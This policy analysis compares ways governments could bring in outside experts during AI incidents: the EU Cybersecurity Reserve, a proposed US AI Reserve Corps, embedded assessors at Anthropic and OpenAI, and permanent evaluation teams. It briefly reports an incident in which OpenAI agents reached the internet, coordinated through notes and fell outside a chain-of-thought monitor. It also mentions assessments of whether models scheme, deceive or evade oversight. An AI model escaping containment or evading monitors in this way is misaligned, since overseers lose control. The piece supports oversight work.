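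A company under attack can receive help from the reserve if it operates in a critical sector, but the request must go through its country's cyber crisis authority or national response team, according to eeNews Europe's *ENISA to manage €36m EU Cybersecurity Reserve*. ENISA then assesses the request. EU institutions apply through their own response team, and ENISA passes requests from eligible non-EU countries to the Commission. The incident must be "significant", "large-scale" or the equivalent, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).

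Each step can prevent waste but takes time. A company with a response firm on retainer can call it directly. An evaluator reserve would need a faster process to influence a decision like the one OpenAI made within two days in July to restart its evaluations.

It is unclear how quickly the European system works in practice. Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations* expected it to be fully operational by the end of 2025. On its page about the reserve, ENISA does not name the companies, promise a response time or list any activations. The October 2026 surge, which reached Europe, would be a good test of the system if ENISA published how many requests it received and how it handled them.

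### Can a company guarantee its people?

ENISA's contracts make the companies responsible for handling refusals. If one responder is ill or unwilling, the company can send another. It can also pay staff to be on call and discipline those who do not answer, which a volunteer corps cannot do.

But a security company can sell the same responder's time to several clients. Suppose a firm has 20 responders and five clients, each promised ten people on retainer. The firm can keep its promises only if no more than two clients call at once. Sygnia's overloaded day in October shows what can happen when too many call.

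A government that hired evaluation companies in this way would need to know how many other clients could claim the same people. It could ask for named experts, limit the number of competing retainers or impose a penalty large enough to make the company keep some staff free. Any of these would raise the price. The government would also have few companies to choose from, and METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, might not want a fee for standing by.

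ENISA checks who controls each company before admitting it. Ownership must lead back to EU countries or their citizens, or to other eligible countries. A similar rule for AI evaluators could exclude leading American groups unless the United States were eligible. It would also miss the conflict of interest most relevant to evaluators, because a European company could pass the check and still earn most of its income from the developer whose model had gone wrong.

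The European system sensibly lets ENISA convert the unused days of experts it has paid for into preventive work, as far as the contract allows. An evaluator reserve could use spare days to read transcripts or rehearse an incident with a power company.

Officials could convert some unused days to exercises each quarter and keep a fixed minimum for emergencies until the end of the year. If a yearly contract covers 100 expert days, none are used by October, and officials convert 80 in November, only 20 are left for an incident in December. If they wait until the last week of the year, the exercise may be rushed and of little value.

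### Presence, goodwill or guaranteed availability

FEMA mainly pays for presence. Michigan pays for training and relies on the volunteers' goodwill. The EU pays for a promise of availability. The difference is clearest when nothing happens, or when someone refuses to come:

| | FEMA reservists | Michigan's corps | EU reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money mainly buys | Days of work at a disaster | Training for people willing to help | A company's commitment to send experts |
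| Cost of a quiet year | Up to 72 paid hours per reservist | About $5,100 per member (2017) | About €12 million, partly for preventive work |
| Consequence of refusing | Possible dismissal after three refusals in a year without good cause | None | Depends on the contract |

Paying AI experts only when they serve is cheap until an incident, but it gives the government little influence over whether they come, because the threat of dismissal does little to persuade a reservist who doesn't want to go.

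A government with $300,000 a year for a reserve of evaluators could pay for 200 days of work during an incident at $1,500 a day, and would spend almost nothing if no incident occurred. It could instead train 60 volunteers at $5,000 each, which is roughly Michigan's cost per member. Or it could pay 25 people $1,000 a month to be on call, but it would then need more money for the days they worked. Apart from Michigan's, these prices are invented, and a senior researcher at an AI company might want much more than $1,000 a month.

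The 60 volunteers may be no more useful than the 25 people on call. If a third of the volunteers and four-fifths of the people on call came, each reserve would supply 20 people. The volunteers would have had more training, but the government would be less sure how many to expect.

Managers could check members' availability cheaply with unannounced drills. Twice a year, they could ask every member to sign in within 12 hours and say whether they could start work the next day. A drill would overstate the response to a real incident, because members can say yes without having to leave their jobs. But managers could remove anyone who failed to answer several drills in a row before the government needed them.

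## The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

In November 2025, researchers from three organisations proposed a National AI Reserve Corps, which would let the American government bring in outside AI experts within days of a crisis. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first published their report, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, and the Institute for Law & AI has since released it too. Like FEMA's reservists, members would serve only when needed. But a corps member could easily work for the company whose model had gone wrong, a conflict of interest that FEMA's reservists don't face when they respond to a hurricane.

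### How someone would join and serve

Suppose an evaluator named Maya, an American who works at a large AI company, joins the corps. Its program office checks her skills and financial interests, arranges a security clearance and adds her to the roster. Maya then goes back to her job between joint exercises, which the report suggests might be "biannual". If that means twice a year, it matches the interval that research on forgetting supports.

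At the start of a crisis, the government would call Maya up and pay her while she was on duty. The Institute for Law & AI wants members to have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Maya would serve as a Special Government Employee, a legal category for people federal agencies take on for up to 130 days a year. An expert could work all 36 days between OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face breach and the final reports, and have 94 days left.

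Maya would also have to work with many people who know little about AI. In the report's power-grid scenario, government experts expected the task force to include the FBI, the Energy Department, FEMA, the electricity regulators and several other agencies. An exercise attended only by AI experts would prepare her poorly for working with such a group.

The institute suggests four possible homes for the corps: the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the obvious home for evaluators because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which one interviewee called the government's leading group for assessing AI. But the centre had just over 20 staff in late 2025, so 30 reservists would outnumber the staff meant to direct them. The Energy Department's National Laboratories have more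 experts and a very powerful supercomputer, but their main work is scientific research.

### The case against simply hiring more people

The institute prefers temporary experts partly because of cost and the need for up-to-date knowledge, but it also doubts that the government could hire hundreds of permanent specialists even if it had the money. Top researchers at leading AI companies can earn millions or tens of millions of dollars a year, while federal salaries reach only the low hundreds of thousands. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and some had left by the time the report came out.

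By a rough calculation, a reserve might cost less than permanent staff. The top of the general federal pay scale was about $163,000 a year in 2025, before local adjustments, or roughly $627 per working day. At that rate, 34 permanent specialists would cost about $5.5 million a year. Suppose a reserve instead paid 200 members for four days of training each and called up 34 of them for 26 working days. It would pay for 1,684 days, which would cost about $1.1 million. Security clearances, at $5,000 or more each, would add at least another $1 million at the start.

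The permanent staff would do over five times as much work in return. The calculation also leaves out the income that members give up. A researcher who earns $1 million a year would normally make $100,000 in those 26 days, and the government would pay about $16,000. The researcher or the employer would have to cover the remaining $84,000 or so.

Hiring may also be less difficult than the institute expected. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reports that the government's two-year Tech Force programme had hired about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026. Few of them are likely to know how to investigate a misbehaving model, but the figure suggests that a short tour in government attracts more technical people than a career there does.

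The institute wants further research on how to hire more people to prevent AI crises, and it does not present the reserve as a substitute for permanent staff. But it says the reserve is the only one of its six recommendations that might meet the need for emergency experts by itself, so the practical obstacles matter a good deal.

### Months of paperwork

The institute looked for existing ways to hire outside experts quickly and found three main candidates:

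| Route | Who can serve | Who pays | Main difficulty in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the employer or both | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, unless the expert works unpaid | Experts cannot do regular employees' work |
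| Schedule A appointment for a "critical hiring need" | Anyone | The agency | Lasts 30 days, renewable once |

The first route could bring in people from METR or Redwood Research, but not from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It usually takes three to six months and can take a year. An agency also can't approve a new organisation in advance, because the approval process starts only when a particular person is being assigned. Once one agency has approved an organisation, others can generally rely on that decision, so the government would benefit from arranging at least one assignment with each likely partner before it needs anyone.

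Even with a signed agreement, the agency or the lending organisation can end an assignment at any time, and official guidance only recommends 30 days' notice. A university could therefore agree to lend an evaluator in a quiet year and recall them on the first day of a crisis. One expert told the researchers that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for this kind of service even when they ask well in advance.

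The expert and consultant route is open to people from AI companies, and they can work on call indefinitely. But federal rules forbid agencies to use it to cover staff shortages, which is the purpose of surge capacity. An agency could argue that investigating an unfamiliar failure differs from its usual testing, but this would be easier for an agency with no evaluators than for one whose evaluators are overworked.

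Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal federal hiring. The exception for critical needs looks the most promising because it has few required steps, although Schedule A hiring generally takes weeks or months. This exception limits each person to 60 days of service in any 12 months. An investigation as long as the one after the Hugging Face breach would require the single permitted extension, and a second investigation of that length in the same year would exceed the limit. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, could create a more suitable exception without going to Congress.

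Special Government Employee status mainly determines which ethics rules apply to someone, so an agency still has to appoint that person in some other way. The corps would save time in a crisis by completing the months-long appointment process beforehand. Its managers could do this under the existing rules for people who work on call.

### Clearances and citizenship

Even a Secret clearance typically takes several months. If Maya's appointment took four months and a Top Secret clearance then took nine, she would be ready to serve 13 months after signing up. A reserve that started recruiting the day after a serious incident would be too late to help with that incident, and probably with the next one.

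The corps could shorten the clearance process by running checks at the same time, accepting clearances from other agencies and using interim clearances. The institute recommends all three, along with more investigators. It also wants agencies to consider asking applicants about past drug use over a shorter period, or granting more waivers, because current standards may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley.

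Only American citizens can obtain many of the clearances a crisis would require, and faster processing would not change that. Non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022, according to a White House report that the institute cites. That figure is not the share of evaluators in the United States whom the rule excludes, because some of those graduates have since left the country or become citizens. The institute could not estimate that share and left the question of non-citizens for later research.

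The corps would need cleared members for the report's military scenarios, but not for every incident. METR and Redwood Research examined the models behind the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, a private company, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the work involved state secrets. For such incidents, the corps could keep a second list of members without clearances. These members could join sooner, and they could include foreign evaluators if the government found a lawful way to appoint or contract them.

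Uncleared members would be much less useful if officials classified an investigation halfway through. In one of the institute's scenarios, a company releases a model that can work out secret details of American spy satellites from public information, and the Defense Department treats the model's answers as classified. A foreign evaluator who had helped find the problem could no longer work on it.

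### Shares, options and the employer's own interests

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, stock options or similar rights. An official with $2 million of stock in a company should not help decide whether that company's main product is safe, and federal ethics rules exist to prevent this. But few people would sell that much stock to serve for three weeks, particularly if they expected its price to rise.

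Maya would have a conflict of interest in any investigation of her company's models even if she sold her shares. Section 208 of the federal criminal code generally bars government employees from working on matters that would affect the finances of an organisation that employs them, and she plans to return to the company after the crisis.

Investigating a rival would be easier, but a damning finding might still send the rival's customers to Maya's employer. Officials would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough to count, and the rival's lawyers would argue the point.

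Special Government Employees face lighter restrictions than career officials, though Section 208 still applies to them. They can usually keep an outside job, and the employer can lawfully keep paying their salary. That would help with the $84,000 gap in the earlier example, but an investigation would look less independent if an AI company paid most of an investigator's wages.

Some restrictions continue after the service ends. Federal employees generally can't advise others, including their regular employer, in connection with work they did for the government. If Maya spent a month studying a backdoor in a rival's model and then went back to a job finding backdoors, she might struggle to keep that work separate from her job. The institute worries that a few weeks of service could restrict someone's later work for much longer.

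### Contracts as a fallback

If the government can't set up a corps, it could make more use of contracts. It already pays many organisations that employ relevant experts. The institute recommends identifying those experts, adding crisis clauses to future agreements and putting some experts on zero-hour contracts, with their clearances done in advance.

Agencies could also sign a broad contract with several companies before they knew how much work they would need. In a crisis, they would issue a specific order under that contract and draw on people who already had clearances. Such contracts take a long time to set up, so they too must be in place before a crisis.

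Using contractors avoids some of the barriers to hiring. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees do not apply to contractors in the same way, and contractors can charge more than a federal salary. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND already work for the government and employ many people with clearances. The institute considers them the most accessible source of experts in the near term, but too small to meet the whole need.

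Contractors and temporary officials fall under different conflict-of-interest rules, but someone from an AI company who investigates a rival has the same reasons to find fault in either role. The contract would need its own rules about disclosure and about who may work on what.

Contracts also depend on relations between the government and the company. The White House's June 2026 directive on AI in national security requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation work. A planner who relied on one AI company's experts could lose all of them over a dispute unrelated to their skills.

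The corps would have two advantages over a collection of contracts. Its members would train together, whereas experts from five contractors might meet for the first time during the crisis. A single office would also keep track of whom it had called. The institute's interviewees said even inside government there was no complete database of AI security experts with clearances, and the institute warns that agencies could compete for the same people.

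Zero-hour contracts could still be a sensible first step. Before Congress set up the corps, an agency could sign up 20 people, run two exercises and see how many came.

### Who is up to date, and who is free?

The corps would rely on private employers to keep its members' skills current at no cost to the government. The employers would pay the members' salaries and provide computing power and access to unreleased models.

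The government pays in another way, because the jobs that keep people most current are also the ones most likely to tie them up in a crisis. Suppose a model made by an invented company, Northlight, starts attacking other companies' networks:

| Where the member works | Knowledge of current models | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Northlight | Best, including the model under investigation | Has a conflict, and is probably already working on the incident |
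| A rival developer | Very good, though mostly of its own models | Northlight will not want to reveal its secrets |
| A nonprofit evaluator | Good | Northlight may have hired the nonprofit already |
| A federally funded research centre | Varies | Other agencies may want the same person |
| A university | Often deep, but more theoretical | Teaching duties, and little experience of emergencies |

Northlight's own staff are the clearest case of double counting. If ten of them are on the government's roster and already investigating the attacks for Northlight, calling them up adds nobody to the investigation. It only changes whom they report to, and it may interrupt their work.

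The problem extends to rival developers when their models might share the fault, because they would need their own evaluators to check for it at the same time the government wanted to borrow those evaluators.

Nonprofit evaluators have fewer financial conflicts, but they are few and well known. In July 2026 OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which the institute had named as sources of expertise eight months earlier. If a corps had existed and included people from both organisations, the government and OpenAI might have called on the same people in the same week.

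The proposal addresses these problems in three ways. The first is information barriers, rules and technical controls that limit what a reservist can see and pass on. Maya might be able to read a rival's transcripts on a government computer but not copy them, and she would have to avoid files about her own employer. These barriers protect documents better than ideas, since Maya would still remember a clever method after she went home.

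Officials could also grant waivers, which let someone work on a matter despite a financial interest. In an emergency, they would have to weigh a person's shares against the need for that person's skills, perhaps within hours. They could do most of this in advance by listing which companies' incidents each member could work on and which would always be off limits.

Barriers and waivers deal with conflicts of interest, but neither gives an employer spare staff. A waiver could let Maya investigate Northlight's model on a day when her own company badly needed her to check its model. The remaining answer, a mixed roster, does more to ease staff shortages, because if the corps draws members from companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres, no single incident should tie up all of them.

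A mixed roster has a drawback, though, because it replaces some of the evaluators whose skills are most current with people who have less access to the newest models. These members would need more of the briefings and transcript practice that company evaluators could skip, and the government would have to pay for that training. The claim that employers maintain the reserve's skills for free therefore applies best to the members who are hardest to call up.

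Each year the corps could find out which staff employers would need to keep, as Finland does, and ask separately about each kind of incident. A company might release ten people for an attack on a hospital, four for an incident at a rival and none for a flaw in a training method it also used. The corps could then plan with a separate number for each kind of incident, because a single total would be misleading.

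### From 200 names to 34 people

Nobody knows how many people the corps could send. The institute based its findings on public documents and on interviews with officials and outside experts, who can describe how long hiring takes or why a university refuses leave. They can't say what share of employers would release staff or how many evaluators would answer a call, because nobody has yet asked a roster of evaluators to serve. AI companies were also reluctant to disclose who worked for them, so the institute calls any map of outside experts a best guess.

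The scenarios also don't show how often a reserve would be useful. The researchers deliberately chose crises in which experts coordinated by the government could add substantially to its existing capacity, and they assigned no probabilities. The scenarios illustrate what a reserve might do, but they aren't evidence that most AI crises would require one.

A planner therefore has to start with assumptions. Every percentage in this example is invented:

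| Step | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in the corps | | 200 |
| Free of conflicts in this incident | 60% | 120 |
| Released by their employers | 50% | 60 |
| Reachable and willing to serve | 70% | 42 |
| Current enough to start work | 80% | 34 |

None of these assumptions is especially pessimistic, but together they leave only one in six members ready to work. The corps would have to enrol about 300 people to send 50. If only 34 people are ready to work, $1 million of clearances costs about $30,000 for each of them.

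Thirty-four people would more than cover a shortage of 16, like the one at the hypothetical institute with 40 evaluators, but not all of them would be evaluators. If the 34 were spread evenly across the institute's eight groups of experts, only about four would specialise in evaluation and red-teaming. A corps meant mainly for that work would have to recruit specifically for it.

Conflicts and employers' willingness to release people are probably the hardest numbers to guess. The next table changes those two and keeps everything else the same:

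| Free of conflicts | 30% released | 50% released | 70% released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13 | 22 | 31 |
| 60% | 20 | 34 | 47 |
| 80% | 27 | 45 | 63 |

The result varies almost fivefold. Raising the release rate from 50% to 70% adds 13 people, the same as enrolling about 80 more members at the original rates. A law requiring employers to give reservists leave might therefore help more than a large recruitment drive, although it could also lead some companies to discourage their staff from joining.

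Even this table oversimplifies, because it treats the factors as independent. Multiplying the percentages assumes that people with conflicts are as likely to be released, and as up to date, as everyone else, but all three factors depend heavily on where someone works.

Suppose half of the 200 members work for AI companies and half work elsewhere. In an incident at one developer, 30% of the company group are free of conflicts, employers release 25% of those, and all of them are current. In the other group, 90% are free of conflicts, employers release 75%, and 60% are current. Everyone is equally likely to be reachable and willing. The averages across the two groups match the percentages in the original example.

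The total is still 34, but only about five of those members come from AI companies. The total is unchanged partly by luck. Members from outside the companies are more likely to be both free of conflicts and released, but less likely to be current, and these effects offset each other. A planner who looked only at the total would miss that the corps had lost nearly all the people who worked with the newest models every day.

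A different incident would change the numbers for everyone at once. Suppose a criminal uses an old, freely downloadable model to attack hospitals. Few American companies have a direct stake, so 90% of the company group are free of conflicts, and employers release half of them. Suppose instead that someone finds a dangerous flaw in a training method that every large developer uses. The companies keep all their staff and also hire some outside evaluators, so employers in the other group release only 50%.

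| Incident | From AI companies | From elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old open model used against hospitals | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Misbehaving model at one developer | 5 | 28 | 34 |
| Flaw shared by all large developers | 0 | 19 | 19 |

(The second row adds up to 34 before rounding.) The same roster supplies 60 people for the attack on hospitals but only 19 for the shared flaw, which could easily be the more dangerous of the two. The government would also most want people who knew the latest models when dealing with the shared flaw, but the corps could send nobody from the companies that build them.

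These three cases suggest judging the corps by how it would handle the worst plausible incident, not an average one. If the government needed 30 people for a flaw shared by all developers, adding company employees to the roster would not help. The corps would need about 60 more members from universities, nonprofits and research centres, or a way to bring its existing ones up to date. If a briefing programme raised the share of members who were up to date from 60% to 90%, the number available would rise from 19 to 28 without new recruits.

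### Washington's response so far

The idea of a technical reserve predates the corps. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president until 2021, proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps so that technologists could work for the government part-time. In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* called for a part-time "Tech Force Reserve". Like the November report, it blamed pay caps, slow hiring and rules that force people to sell their shares.

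In its national security directive of June 5, the White House gave OPM 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline by starting work, since the directive sets no date for enrolling the first member. The directive also doesn't specify the reserve's size, pay rate, training or call-up rules, and it makes everything subject to available funds.

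The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this in grander terms, as "establishing" a reserve of "top non-governmental experts". Famous researchers might impress Congress, but an investigation also needs people willing to spend a week reading transcripts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, refers to private-sector talent. The directive's wording is broader and leaves room for academics and nonprofit evaluators. Based on the sizing example, the reserve would probably need these two groups most.

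The reserve may mostly do work other than incident response. It appears in a part of the directive about building capacity to adopt AI, and its stated purpose is to support federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed", which could include helping the Pentagon choose software. The White House defines "AI incident response" at the end of the directive but never uses the term in its published orders, though a classified annex that was due within 90 days might.

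Other parts of the directive could help evaluators more directly. The White House ordered agencies to develop standard methods for testing AI in national security and to seek partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming exercises. It also asked for a plan for computing facilities that includes an AI test range. Reservists who had practised there with a company's staff would need less time to learn its systems in an emergency.

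Three days after the directive, Small Wars Journal (2026) called the reserve "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among its practical challenges. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more worried about whether the reserve will last. It points out that the reserve has no funding of its own and no basis in law, so the next president could abandon it. ARI wants Congress to fix this through the annual defence bill.

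The June House drafts of that bill for fiscal year 2027 included a trial of Tech Force in the Pentagon and another program for quickly recruiting people with technical skills. ARI's list of the drafts' talent provisions does not include a reserve. The trial would place engineers in ordinary government posts, so it would reveal little about whether people with other jobs would come when called.

Congress would also have to decide whether employers must give reservists leave. The White House states in the directive that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. If Maya joined the Strategic Reserve and her employer refused to give her leave, the directive would give her no claim against the company. FEMA's reservists were in a similar position until Congress changed the law in 2022.

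## Embedded assessors, expert panels and permanent teams as alternatives

A government could employ AI evaluators full-time instead of training a reserve. If it can pay for 600 days of evaluators' time a year, it could give 150 reservists four days of training each or employ nearly three full-time evaluators. If one in six reservists could serve when called, as in the example of the 200-member corps, the reserve would provide 25 people.

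Three embedded evaluators can't do the work of 25 in an emergency, but they work all year. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when nobody would have called up a reserve, three evaluators reading transcripts inside OpenAI would have had a fair chance of noticing that its agents were getting onto the internet.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host a team of them and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. He wanted them to check that the company kept its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to assess both how it trains models and the finished models.

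Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced the first such team, from METR. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

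Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust that METR chose sensibly among them.

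In an incident, this kind of redaction would hurt other developers more than the responders, who would see everything. Suppose METR found that one of Anthropic's training methods made models hide their mistakes. Other companies that used the method would want the details to check their own models, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to remove them.

### Four narrower pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16 the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their published terms are more limited:

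| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
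| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The other three are closer to independent inspectors, but OpenAI controls what they see. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

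Apollo faces a different restriction. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. In September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

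Critics soon compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reports these comments, adds that Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

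Embedded assessors' lack of access to Slack could matter a good deal in an incident. On June 27 OpenAI's on-call staff discussed an alert and decided to let the run continue. If a similar discussion took place on Slack today, an embedded assessor would learn of it only if someone told them.

### Already inside when the alert comes

If an assessor with broad access had been working at OpenAI on that day in June, she would have had a company laptop, an account and some idea of where the logs were. By that afternoon, when a reservist called in the morning would still have been waiting for a login, she could have read the agents' messages and asked the responders why agents that were supposed to work alone were leaving notes for one another.

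Bringing new evaluators into a company takes time even when the company wants them there. Transluce announced its pilot on November 13, and its access was due to begin roughly three weeks later, in early December. OpenAI first had to review each person for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. By contrast, OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations in July took two days.

An assessor can also find weaknesses when nothing has gone wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether a company's monitors cover everything it runs. One of OpenAI's failures in July was that its chain-of-thought monitor didn't cover the evaluations that led to the breach. Someone with lists of the current runs and the monitored runs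 could have found the gap by comparing them.

But the assessors OpenAI has now might have missed the same breach. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, whereas the July breach happened during evaluations. Transluce will mostly read transcripts of finished runs. Apollo has the most relevant remit, since it covers evaluations and internal use, but its access is also limited by agreement.

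OpenAI could add an assessor to the list of people its monitors page automatically. This would cost almost nothing and would make the assessors useful in the first half-hour, when no reserve could help.

### Few people, and only by invitation

Anthropic hosts six METR staff, and Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI. Even if METR, Transluce and Goodfire each sent six more to OpenAI, there would be only 30 embedded assessors at two of the world's largest AI developers, and most of them would have a narrow assignment.

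They are also there temporarily. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al.) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. If incidents were equally likely on any day of the year, its team would be on site for about one in nine. Transluce plans a longer assessment in early 2027, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

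SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accounting rules would probably treat some such ties as conflicts of interest. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports a month after the essay appeared. That addresses part of the complaint but not the point about authority, because Anthropic could presumably still ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

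Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which supports embedded evaluation, warns that it will achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

A company also cannot easily lend its assessors to another company. The METR team at Anthropic knows Anthropic's tools, and if a model at Google misbehaved, the team would need Google's permission and some time to learn its systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does describe a four-week exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but METR had arranged it in advance with the agreement of all four companies.

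If a dangerous flaw affected every developer at once, everyone would want METR's help. METR would be embedded at two companies, known to the others, and probably on the government's list. Paying for more embedded assessors would make the double-counting worse unless the money also trained new people.

### Sixty experts for Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission opened applications in June 2025 for up to 60 members, with renewable two-year terms. Like reservists, members do this work alongside other jobs.

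Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of their interests. This excludes the people who work with the newest models every day, but the loss might be smaller than it seems. In the example of a misbehaving model at one developer, only five of the 34 available corps members came from AI companies, and when every developer shared the flaw, none of the available members did. Excluding these people from the start also lets a panel know which members it can rely on.

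The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Commission may then demand information from the developer and evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do the evaluation, and it can fine a developer that refuses them access.

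This gives part-time experts a legal means of getting access to a model, which neither METR nor an American reservist has. Their access doesn't depend on the developer inviting them or liking what they wrote last time.

The panel would still be poorly suited to emergencies. An alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to, and nothing in the Act requires 20 members to drop their work and report within a day. National authorities can ask members for help, and the law allows the EU to charge the authorities for it, but this arrangement is designed for enforcement cases that last months. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the Commission might have had trouble showing that the Act applied.

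### A developer's own list of testers

OpenAI tried something closer to a roster in September 2023, when it invited experts in fields from chemistry to political science to join a Red Teaming Network. Members kept their jobs, and OpenAI paid them for the projects they joined. Some might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, at most a third of the training time suggested earlier for a reserve of evaluators.

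OpenAI chose which members of the network to use for each model, and they did planned testing before release. A chemist can do useful work in an afternoon by trying to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, but nobody can learn their way around a company's training logs in that time. The network would therefore have been little help in an incident, even if OpenAI had wanted to use it that way.

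OpenAI seems to have shifted its emphasis since then from individuals to organisations with their own methods. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company coordinated outside assessments of whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, scheme, evade oversight, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. An organisation can keep its test software and experience from one model to the next, whereas a list of individuals preserves little beyond their contact details. For the same reason, a reserve should probably include some existing teams.

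### Permanent staff in London and Washington

Governments can also employ more evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had just over 20 late that year.

Permanent teams build relationships that would be hard to form during a crisis. When the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, the two sides met roughly weekly. OpenAI prepared special versions of its systems for the institute and gave it non-public testing resources, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers probed a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and they tested it again. By the end, they knew how the system had failed before and whom to call about new failures.

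But a permanent team is not necessarily stable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that the American centre was about to get a new director, Chris Fall. In June the White House directed agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff faster, but the administration has also pushed thousands of full-time technology workers out of the government. Its main cybersecurity agency alone has lost more than 1,000 people.

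The White House has since given AI more political attention but has not announced many more testers. In September President Trump suggested creating an "AI Force", which *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’* (Graham, 2026) compares to the Space Force, the military branch created in his first term. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). His job is to lead policy discussions, so the appointment does not give the government anyone new to read transcripts.

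AI companies have also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord should increase demand for evaluators, and unless it also increases the supply, the government will compete with the companies for them.

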